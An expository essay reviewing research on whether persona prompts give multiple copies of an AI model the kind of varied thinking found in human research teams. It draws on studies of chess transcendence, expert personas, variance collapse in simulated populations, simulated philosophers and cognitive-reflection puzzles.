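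In a third experiment, the researchers trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rewarding it only for correct Countdown answers in the right format, not for conversation. Over 250 rounds of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model's output included more questions addressed to itself and more contradictions of its own earlier statements. Shifts of perspective became more common until about round 160, then declined as the model began to find answers with fewer of them.

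Kim and colleagues also first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues between characters, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 rounds of further training, the Qwen models that had learned from dialogues reached about 38 per cent accuracy, against 28 per cent for the others. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 rounds were 40 per cent and 18 per cent. This is better evidence than the judge's descriptions, because both groups had the same problems and the same correct answers. Dialogue seems to help small models learn to reason, at least in a game where it is often right to try another approach.

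Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. For a team of copies, it matters more whether the voices in one copy's reasoning bring up ideas that another copy's would miss, and the study didn't compare copies in this way. If the study's account is right, persona prompts may even be less useful, because a reasoning model that already produces its own sceptic gains less from being told to be sceptical.

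### How a model can outperform the people it learned from

A model can also benefit from variety among the people whose data it learned from, without simulating any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean that a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data. They trained models only to predict the next move in chess games from Lichess. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1000 and another from games by players rated up to 1300, but both reached ratings of around 1500.

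The explanation depends on the temperature at which the model picks its moves. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that player i makes move y in position x. If all k players are equally represented, a model that predicts them perfectly learns their average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in the same proportions as the players it learned from. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, so it can't beat the best player. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the most probable move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players.

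Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one but finds the best move in the other two. A model that copies their average behaviour plays the best move two thirds of the time, as each player does, but a model that always picks the most popular move gets all three positions right.

Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern. Two of their models surpassed the players they learned from, but only at low temperatures, and the improvement came mainly from a small share of positions. In the games they analysed, lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Its training games contained less varied moves in common positions, and Zhang and colleagues think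 this gave the vote fewer individual errors to cancel out.

This process depends on the players' variety, but the model's answers don't preserve it. If one player sees a brilliant move in a fourth position and the other two choose the same ordinary one, the vote discards the brilliant move. At a temperature of 1, the model would play it a third of the time, but it would also make the old blunders again. A persona prompt could do better if it selected the player who sees the brilliant move in the fourth position without bringing back that player's blunder elsewhere. Transcendence shows that a model can pool many people's judgement into one better answer, but it is no evidence that a prompt can separate their judgements again.

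Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this kind of pooling with invented facts. They created simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, then trained a small language model, GPT-2, on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

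Real experts often share misconceptions, so a vote can go wrong. Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to surpass its sources, which they call skill selection. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, and they are more often right about it. A model that has learned who tends to write about what can therefore give a lawyer's answer to a legal question, even if most people would answer it wrongly. For two experts a and b, they express the condition as

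E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition holds when, on the whole, experts who write more about a question also answer it better.

Skill selection supports the idea that a model can keep specialists' knowledge apart from popular opinion, but it also suggests a limit on what personas add. A question about contract law already resembles the texts that lawyers write, so the model may draw on their knowledge without the instruction "You are a lawyer". A persona is more likely to help when the wording of a problem points to the wrong field. For example, a question about traffic jams might lead the model to draw on road planning when an expert in fluid dynamics would have a better method.

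### Combining what no one person knows

A more ambitious claim is that a model could combine perspectives that no person has ever held at once. No one has read more than a tiny fraction of the research literature, and two specialists whose combined ideas would solve a problem may never meet. A single model can learn from both. If it can also combine what it has learned, it could reach answers that none of the people who wrote its training data had found.

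Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. In their test, answering a question requires two facts, and no expert knows both. For instance, one expert might know the town where an inventor was born, while another knows which country that town is in, and the model has to name the country. They argue that the model can do this if it represents both experts' knowledge in a common form, and if learning to join facts is simpler than memorising every combination. Their proposed conditions for all three kinds of transcendence include a sufficiently varied set of experts, and they report that their experiments confirmed these conditions.

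Combining two facts is a much smaller task than combining two research traditions. Zhang and colleagues state that their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, since those results come from removing errors. The forward-looking claim therefore depends on abilities that neither experiment measured, such as noticing that a method from one field fits a problem in another.

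Even if the claim is true, it supports a different conclusion from the fifth step of the argument. A model that combines cryptography with law is one thinker with unusually broad knowledge. Every copy has the same breadth, so a hundred copies may all propose the same obvious combinations. The people running them could vary their proposals by assigning starting directions instead of characters. For example, fifty fields make 1,225 pairs, and each copy could explore a different one.

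## The case that personas leave the underlying thinking unchanged

Sceptics doubt that the character a prompt selects does any thinking of its own. They can still accept that a model may well learn about many authors and that a prompt may select among them.

Those who think personas leave the underlying thinking unchanged give four reasons. A persona prompt adds only a few words to the model's context, so any knowledge or skill the character shows must already be in the weights. The model learned many of its characters from other people's descriptions of them, so it tends to reproduce a reputation or a stereotype. The same network evaluates which ideas look promising, whichever character is speaking. And a character can state a person's view without having done the years of work that made it productive for that person.

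### Einstein and Bohr on one set of weights

Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies would have highly correlated biases. He adds that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Someone who thinks personas supply diversity would answer that half the copies could be told to be Bohr.

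Much of what those copies would write is easy to predict. Einstein thought that physics should describe a world that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that quantum mechanics was therefore incomplete. Bohr thought that physicists could not separate the properties of a quantum object from the experiment that measures them. Both men published a great deal, and historians have written more about them, so a model can reproduce their positions, style and favourite arguments. Developers often want this. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) includes a prompt for writing conversations with Einstein, which calls for his "characteristic wit" and requires every statement to fit his documented views. This rule makes the character convincing, but it would prevent a physicist from ever having a new idea.

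Suppose the two personas instead have to work on an open problem, such as how gravity behaves at very small scales. The Einstein persona would probably begin by imagining what a falling observer sees, and the Bohr persona by asking what an instrument could measure. One starting point might work better than the other, but both personas would then draw on the same knowledge of physics and the same mathematical habits.

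The real disagreement between Einstein and Bohr produced arguments that went beyond their starting positions. In 1930 Einstein described a box of light with a clock that opens a shutter and releases a single photon. Weighing the box before and after would give the photon's energy, and the clock would give its release time, although the uncertainty principle rules out knowing both exactly. Bohr replied that weighing the box moves it in a gravitational field, which by Einstein's own theory of relativity disturbs the clock enough to save the principle. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen made a new argument about pairs of separated particles, which John Bell developed in 1964 into a prediction that experimenters could test.

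A model can retell all of this because people wrote it down. Sceptics doubt that two personas could produce a new exchange of this kind, in which each side must find an objection nobody has made yet.

A new topic is therefore a better test than a famous debate. *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae* (2023) describes an early attempt. Asked to name two dead physicists, one an expert in quantum mechanics and the other in symmetry, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 suggested Richard Feynman and Emmy Noether. The exercise then explored ideas suggested by the title of a recent paper on a double-slit experiment with slits separated in time instead of space, a topic researchers had not yet studied when the model's training data ended. But an experimenter would have to ask the same questions without the physicists' names to tell whether the personas were responsible for any good ideas.

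### What a persona cannot add

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo give the example of a model whose training data left out a particular chemical interaction. Telling the model to play devil's advocate won't help, because its simulated critic will generally have the same gap.

The best reply is that a model's default answer may use only part of what its weights contain. The Professor Smith prompt raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, even though it contained none of those answers. Personas can't exceed the model's limits, but those limits may be much wider than its default answers suggest.

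Experiments with expert personas give this reply mixed support. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When the prompt gave it the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, although there is only one.

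Long expert personas did better on open-ended tasks, raising scores in five of eight categories. Answers on science and engineering gained 0.60 points out of ten, while those on coding lost 0.65. Hu and colleagues think the science persona added no facts but gave the answers a clearer structure, which the language model scoring them rated higher. With two reasoning models, every persona improved the answers on reasoning, coding and science, whatever its supposed expertise. That suggests the extra text helped and the character hardly mattered.

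Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported somewhat more favorable results in *Principled Personas*. Expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also cites a study that improved reasoning accuracy by choosing, for each question, between an answer with a persona and one without. This can improve on the default only if the persona gets some questions right that the default gets wrong.

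These results are evidence against the claim that personas change only a model's style, since a change of style alone wouldn't turn right answers into wrong ones. But they don't show that personas add much useful knowledge. Hu and colleagues' results for reasoning models are the most discouraging, because a company would choose those models for research.

### Characters written from the outside

People write far more about what physicists are like than about how a particular physicist spends an ordinary afternoon. A model told to be a physicist may therefore imitate the physicist described in popular articles, who admires elegant equations. Similarly, a simulated sceptic may ask for a larger sample even when sample size isn't the problem.

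Researchers have documented this tendency mainly in personas defined by race, gender or religion. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that Black personas often described themselves with words such as "resilience" and "strength", and Middle Eastern personas with words such as "faith". Such descriptions were less common when the prompt gave the persona a name instead of a demographic label, or used an interview format, so the stereotype comes partly from the prompt.

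*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that adding detail won't solve the problem, because a persona treats identity as fixed while real people behave differently from one situation to the next. Einstein, for example, is famous as a critic of quantum mechanics, but in 1905 he helped found quantum theory by proposing that light comes in discrete packets. A persona built on his later reputation might argue against the kind of idea he once had.

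Einstein and Bohr also left papers and letters, so a model can learn from their own words as well as from other people's descriptions. This is the best reply to the stereotype argument, although it applies better to a famous physicist than to "a beginner". In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) used people's own words to build personas for a simulated social network. They gave each agent a name, a biography and up to five earlier posts from a real account, and ran the personas on five models. They could identify the underlying model from the wording of the resulting posts with 92 per cent accuracy, and the persona with 33 per cent.

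The gap is smaller than it looks because the chance rates differ. Guessing among five models would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the 33 per cent success rate for personas was fourteen times better than chance. Both the model and the persona clearly affected the writing. But the study measured vocabulary and popularity, so it can't show whether the personas reasoned differently.

### The same judge behind every voice

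A research project involves thousands of small judgements about what to read, which result to trust and when to give up. If one network makes all these judgements, its personas may propose different ideas but still agree on which to abandon.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the research judgement of populations of agents. They gave the agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then used a language model to compare the proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026, on features such as problem, motivation and approach. On average, the proposals matched the new papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. With populations up to 17 times larger, the match levelled off well below the human level.

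Different starting points made the agents' proposals more varied without bringing them much closer to the human papers. The table gives the scores for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on machine learning systems. The diversity score measures how little a proposal has in common with similar proposals, and the matching score measures how much of the human papers' content the proposals cover.

| | Diversity of ideas | Match with human papers |
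|---|---|---|
| Agents with no assigned topic | 16.9 | 1.4 |
| Agents with assigned topics and access to earlier proposals | 53.3 | 2.3 |
| Human papers | 85.0 | 13.6 |

Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from agents gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. Their ratings give little support to the view that a low match means the agents found good ideas that people had missed. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often worked on the same problems as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

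This result would be expected if the agents shared the same underlying judgement, but other explanations also fit. The agents had different topics and information, not different characters. All six models in the study fell well short of the human level, so poor judgement may be common to language models rather than a result of using one model for a whole team.

A persona can also change a copy's judgement, because the copy judges ideas with the persona in its context. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) compared a model given nine examples of ratings from a group of experts with one given examples from a single expert. On one criterion, technical validity, the single-expert model's top half of the ideas included 62 per cent of that expert's top half. The group model's top half included 46 per cent, and random choice would give about 50.

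Other work supports this. In *InnoEval* (2026), simulated reviewers of research ideas have access to different shares of the relevant literature, and adding more reviewers improved the evaluations. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) found that a panel of personas based on earlier evidence agreed with people about software interfaces far more closely than a single judge did. In each case the persona came with past ratings, selected reading or other evidence, which an instruction merely to judge like Bohr does not supply.

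Human researchers can share a bad judgement too. Economists' shared assumptions about market stability left nearly every major model unable to predict the financial crisis of 2008. Singer and Garzino Demo recall that an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea almost stopped. But a few researchers kept working on it, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. A thousand copies of an AI model that had all read the 1950s study might all have given up. Their operators could avoid this by telling fifty of them to keep investigating bacteria, which would give those copies a different starting direction without requiring a persona.

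### Views without the work behind them

A persona isn't committed to its views the way a person can be. Bohr defended his view of quantum mechanics for decades, and his reputation depended on it, but a model playing Bohr need only write something that fits the conversation so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a model asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object.

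*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested how deeply a model takes on a character's beliefs. The researchers used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and collected statements each would have believed but that are now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones.

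A prompt alone made Meta's Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but the probe still placed the character's false beliefs much closer to false statements than to true ones. Further training on 300 answers in character raised the score of those beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

The researchers also wrote one of these beliefs into the trained model's own reply, then told it that many experts disagreed. The model defended the belief 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true statements the character would also have accepted. When a later question depended on the false belief, the model reasoned from it about a third of the time.

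Some of this reluctance is welcome, since a research team doesn't need a copy that believes in the aether. The probe may also detect how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Still, Einstein and Bohr were useful to each other because neither gave way at the first objection. If a persona drops its view as soon as another copy disagrees, the disagreement ends before the team can learn from it.

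Sturgeon and colleagues got more commitment from a deeper method, Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it further on the character's reflections about itself. The resulting models defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Developers would need a way to give a simulated Bohr his persistence without making him deny later physics.

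A persona might also gain depth through work. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) gives each research agent a general approach to science and a set of specific skills, such as particular statistical models and ways of checking results. Such an agent could then build up its own reading, notes and failed experiments. After a month, the Einstein and Bohr copies might disagree because each had seen evidence that the other hadn't. Their personas would have helped send them in different directions, but most of the difference would have come from the month's work.

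### Building variety into the workers

Trammell thinks that AI teams currently have much less cognitive diversity than human teams of the same size, which he calls "a severe limitation". He expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. He thinks this should happen through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, and continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. He gives no measurements to support either the comparison or the prediction. The experiments with historical characters suggest that training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can, but that a small amount of training may not. Workers with different weights are no longer strictly copies, so if training did make AI teams more diverse, that wouldn't show that personas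 were enough.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue more generally that breakthroughs should come from diverse groups of agents. Hard problems have many promising approaches that lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. A diverse group tries more approaches and is slower to settle on a bad one. It can also let some members take risks while others stay cautious, which is hard for one researcher to do. Critics say a model trained on nineteenth-century evidence would have dismissed powered flight. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that most experts dismissed it too. The Wright brothers succeeded because the wider community left room for a few people to try.

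They chose successful historical cases and worked backwards, so the cases support this only weakly. Many varied communities may have failed to solve their problems. Their reasoning about dead ends is stronger, and it applies to any group whose members get stuck in different places.

Singer and Garzino Demo propose three ways to produce such a group. Developers can raise the temperature so that copies of a model more often make unlikely choices. They can assign personas, so that in a social crisis an economist considers incentives while a political theorist considers power and historical precedent. Or they can use models with different training data and architectures. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the last to do the most to reduce shared errors. They don't count the "experts" inside some large models, because developers train those parts together towards a single goal.

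A persona can change which facts a copy considers without changing which facts it knows, so their support for personas need not conflict with their criticism of simulated critics. The economist and the theorist might notice different causes of a crisis, but neither could supply a cause missing from the training data.

Singer and Garzino Demo also want some groups to work separately, so that a cautious manager can't stop a strange idea before anyone has developed it. One group would publish its results, and another that hadn't seen its reasoning would try to reproduce them. Copies of a single model could work this way, although the second group might still accept the same mistake as the first.

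## Whether personas differ from one another as people do

If personas supply the variety of a human community, the answers from a large group of them should vary about as much as the answers from a large group of people. One convincing persona is no evidence of this, because a lack of variety appears only across a group. A simulated retired nurse who worries about hospital funding is believable on her own, but if a thousand simulated nurses all worry about it, they vary less than real nurses, some of whom don't.

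Suppose that 60 per cent of the retired nurses in a town support a tax rise. If a model has to guess what one of them thinks, its best guess is that she supports it. If it makes the same guess for a hundred personas, each answer is plausible, but support among the personas is 100 per cent. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

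People differ both between groups and within them, where a group is everyone who shares a description such as "retired nurse". A model that gives every persona the typical answer for its description keeps the differences between groups but loses those within them. Simulated survey samples can therefore get average opinions right and still leave out most of the disagreement. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls this narrowing "variance collapse". An ordinary statistical formula that predicts each person's answer from a description would also produce too narrow a spread, so a narrow spread alone doesn't show that the personas share a way of thinking.

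Random sampling could in principle restore the missing part, since a model could answer "yes" for 60 nurses and "no" for 40. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that even when a post-trained model can describe how opinion in a group divides, its separate answers don't follow those proportions.

### Measuring a crowd of personas

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a whole population of personas differs from a human one. The researchers built 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and medical history. They ran the personas on eight post-trained models, four of which had extra training for role-play. Each persona rated itself on a 44-statement personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral situations and wrote three short self-introductions.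 For the questionnaire, the researchers also had answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

Two ratings fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 44 ratings fix a point in a space with 44 dimensions. The human respondents form a cloud in that space, and so do the personas. Xiao and colleagues compared the clouds in three ways:

- Coverage measures how much of the human cloud the personas reach. Around each person, the researchers drew a ball just large enough to include a set number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one persona.
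- Uniformity measures how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. A score of about 0.5 means an irregular scatter, like raindrops on a pavement, and a score near 1 means tight clumps.
- Complexity estimates how many independent directions the personas vary in. For points along a string, looking twice as far finds twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it finds four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. The researchers estimated d from the distances between neighbours.

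All three are necessary because a population can do well on one and badly on another. Xiao and colleagues show that a single line through a cloud of points can reach a coverage of 0.89, even though everything on the line varies in only one direction. The table gives results for people and five of the eight models.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity, personality | Complexity, moral judgement |
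|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | not measured |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 41.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 45.3 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 42.6 |

Qwen3-4B's personas covered most of the human range but varied along only half as many dimensions as people do. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, gave the middle rating 83.7 per cent of the time on the personality questionnaire. Almost all of MiniMax-M2-Her's personas lay outside the human range, although the model would rank best if judged only on uniformity and complexity. It also followed its prompts poorly. Most of the variety in its self-introductions was noise, because three introductions for the same persona differed almost as much as introductions for different personas.

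Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only slightly, and the personas became more clumped. Another ten thousand personas of the same kind would probably fall into the existing clumps.

Personas that followed their prompts more closely didn't vary as people do either. The prompts assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In the models whose personas followed these levels most closely, the "high" and "low" groups were more than six within-group standard deviations apart. For Qwen3-32B the gap was 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, but that comparison is too harsh because the prompts assigned opposite traits on purpose. If a trait follows a normal curve, the top and bottom thirds of a human population are about four standard deviations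 apart. Even by that standard the personas were caricatures, with everyone in the "high" group at nearly the same extreme.

Extra training for role-play made the populations narrower. Coverage was 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, the same model after further training on characters from fiction. With Qwen3-32B, similar training lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and coverage was 0.38 in a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred outputs.

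A test on one task can't establish how varied a model's personas are on another. CoSER-Llama-8B had the least varied personalities but the most complex moral judgements. Qwen3-4B gave all 1,144 personas the same answer to 17 of the 131 moral questions. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so high complexity may not mean that the personas disagree as people do. A persona's assigned politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in its moral answers, and some of that variation may have been random.

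In their self-introductions, the models mentioned a persona's gender 89 per cent of the time on average and its country 86 per cent, but its age only 30 per cent and its social class 23 per cent. This suggests that some differences between personas are lost because the models often ignore the attributes behind them. If a model ignores every attribute that distinguishes two personas, they are in effect the same persona.

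Most of the eight models were small, and none was a general-purpose system from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Collapse persisted in the larger Qwen models, which is some evidence that increasing a model's size doesn't prevent it. But the study doesn't show whether collapse also occurs in the models that companies now use for research.

### Why more detail may not help

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found, in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, that adding detail to thinly described personas can bring them closer together. They began with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background. At each stage they had the personas answer questions of taste and opinion, averaged the model's internal activity during the answers, and measured the distances between the personas' averages.

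On a large Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest. The researchers call this "persona manifold collapse", the manifold being the region of the model's internal space that the personas occupy. All the models they tested showed some contraction. The contraction was about 59 per cent in the post-trained version of the large Qwen model and 35 per cent in its base version.

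Longer prompts didn't explain why the distances between personas shrank. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes fixed and varied the description from a short table to a story of more than 2,000 tokens, the distances didn't steadily shrink. They think the attributes interfere with one another. Some combinations, such as education with gender, stayed distinct, while adding politics or income often blurred the personas.

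But internal distance measures thinking only indirectly. Rich descriptions in a shared format may make answers more alike in style without making the reasoning more alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises a similar problem with numerical measures of text similarity, which can't distinguish similarity caused by a shared idea from similarity caused by a shared prompt and house style.

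Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also checked behaviour. They found pairs of human groups that strongly disagreed about politics, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and tested whether personas of those groups showed the same pattern of disagreement. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement was at best 0.30, and it was sometimes negative, as with GPT-4o on websites (−0.37). Choosing only pairs with strong disagreement probably lowered these figures, since a correlation is harder to detect when every case is near one end of the scale.

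In their practical test, personas with only an age and a gender predicted with 70 per cent accuracy whether marketing emails would get many clicks, compared with 59 per cent for detailed customer profiles and 50 per cent for ordinary prompts. The extra description removed some of the benefit of using personas. If the same happens in research, a page of biography may distinguish a simulated physicist from a simulated chemist less well than a single line would.

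### Simulated philosophers

Philosophers' views are more relevant to research than people's ratings of their own personality, because philosophers are trained experts who disagree about hard questions and give reasons for their positions. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated 277 real philosophers on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt described a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and the model chose positions on 100 questions from a survey of the profession.

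The real philosophers' answers to a question, scored from 0 for rejecting a position to 1 for accepting it, had an average variance of 0.062. For the simulated philosophers, the average was between 0.026 and 0.043, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the human figure, but it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on ten questions.

The models also exaggerated how strongly a philosopher's specialism predicts their views. One survey question asks what makes someone the same person over time, and one possible answer, the biological view, is that they remain the same living organism. Four of the models made specialists in the philosophy of biology an average of 43 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to accept this view. Among the real philosophers, the difference was 11 points and not statistically significant, and a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers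 reported no significant effect. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models relied on associations between words, such as "biology" in the specialism and "biological" in the answer.

Some of the associations were accurate. In the larger survey, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism, far more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this pattern. The models did worst on questions that professional training doesn't settle, such as immortality or capital punishment. Two people with the same education may disagree about capital punishment because of something in their lives that isn't in their academic profiles.

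Shi and Haupt's method probably made the simulated philosophers look more uniform than necessary. They set the temperature to zero, which removed the variation that random sampling would have added. The real philosophers also answered only 19 per cent of the questions, usually those closest to their expertise, while the models answered between 36 and 70 per cent. Fewer than five people in the sample specialised in the philosophy of biology, which makes the 11-point figure unreliable.

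The exaggerated links between beliefs are harder to attribute to the method, because similar results appear in other populations. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with a national survey of Americans on 52 attitudes and found that the personas' beliefs were much more tightly connected than people's. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found the same with 37 models on questionnaires about work. The median model's answers had about half the spread of people's answers, and qualities that vary separately in people tended to vary together in personas, as if a persona who was good at one part of a job had to be good at the rest.

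Shi and Haupt tried to fix this by training a small model further on philosophers' real answers. The links between its answers became more realistic, but it then assigned all 277 philosophers the same answer on 15 questions.

### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

A better test would have the personas solve problems instead of stating opinions. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) ran an early one in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, using language models to simulate the participants in four well-known kinds of experiment. Recent models reproduced the human results in three of them, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, the gain from averaging many people's estimates. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, produced unrealistically accurate participants, an effect the paper calls a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

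*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in much more detail, using tests of cognitive reflection, which are short puzzles with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. One asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27, though a hole contains no dirt. The mistakes are informative because people who don't stop to reflect tend to give one particular wrong answer instead of a random one.

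The researchers gave 473 adults in Britain and the United States two reflection tests of four puzzles each, one published and one new. Because the second test was new, no model could have learned from published data how often people miss its questions. Participants also completed questionnaires about their personality and how much they enjoy thinking, and wrote about what they would do in two difficult situations.

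Weatherhead and colleagues then created personas with the same range of traits. Each prompt included a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4, based on people's scores on the published test. They did seven runs across four models, each with 471 personas.

The traits in the prompts explained between 74 and 96 per cent of the variation in how the personas described themselves on the questionnaires. Most of the correlations between traits matched those found in people.

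The personas' puzzle scores did not vary as people's do. In all four runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona answered every puzzle correctly, including those whose prompts called for the lowest level of reflection. On the other three models, between 49 and 82 per cent of personas got full marks on the new test, compared with 8 per cent of people. Most of the personas without full marks scored 0 or 1. Most people (69 per cent) scored from 1 to 3.

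Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of mistakes. On the published test, 33.3 per cent of its answers were the tempting wrong ones, the same as the human rate after adjusting for people who had seen the puzzles before. On both tests, the puzzles that tempted its personas most and least often were the same as for people. But its average was nearly human because half of its personas made no mistakes and others made too many. On the published test, only 20 per cent of its personas scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73 per cent of people.

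The two tests were also almost interchangeable for the personas. In people, scores on the published test and the new one correlated at 0.36, so someone could do well on one and badly on the other. In the three persona runs with any variation, they correlated at between 0.88 and 0.97. Weatherhead and colleagues think these models applied the reflection level as a general pattern of answering, whereas a person's ability to see through a puzzle depends partly on the puzzle.

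Smaller trials with 150 personas suggest that some models produce these mistakes deliberately. Turning off Claude Sonnet 5's extended reasoning reduced its rate of tempting wrong answers from 17.3 to 2.3 per cent. If its unreflective personas had been answering on impulse, less reasoning should have led to more mistakes. More likely, the model uses the extra reasoning to work out which mistake its character would make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave tempting wrong answers only when the researchers stated in the prompt that plausible wrong answers were part of the role.

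Other models differed widely in the same trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting wrong answer in 2,400, while Claude Fable 5 gave such answers 36.2 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. The trials used equal numbers of personas at each reflection level, so they can't show whether Fable's scores would vary as much as people's do in a realistic population.

The written situations are closer to a researcher's work, because people had to weigh conflicting evidence and decide what to check. In one, a doctor recommends a medicine and a video on social media casts doubt on it. Three language models coded each response for 15 behaviours across the two situations, such as asking friends, consulting a regulator or refusing the medicine.

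In every run, between 8 and 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among personas than among people. The personas consulted official sources and made moral appeals far more often, and in six of the seven runs at least 96 per cent of them expressed worry about the medicine. Personas assigned a higher reflection level consulted regulators more, so the prompt had some effect. But it did more to change how often personas used a shared approach than to give them different approaches.

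### Whether a research team should resemble a population

A research director could reasonably reply that none of this is a defect. Human scientists aren't a random sample of the public either, and a hundred of them would probably do much better on these puzzles than the public does. If every persona avoids a common mistake, such as thinking that a hole contains dirt, the team loses some human variety but gains accuracy. A team looking for a proof doesn't need such mistakes, unlike a social scientist who wants to predict how voters will behave.

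This objection is right about the reflection scores. Full marks on an easy puzzle are also little evidence of whether personas think alike, since two people can find the same answer by different methods. One might notice at once that the question is a trick, while the other starts to multiply, then imagines digging and stops. To compare the personas' methods, researchers would need problems hard enough that even a strong model sometimes fails, or a way to examine how each persona reached its answer.

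The objection also allows that personas could vary in ways no human population does. A team of such personas might explore ideas that people neglect. The result for MiniMax-M2-Her doesn't support this possibility, since much of the model's variety came from chance rather than from the personas, but it doesn't rule it out for other models.

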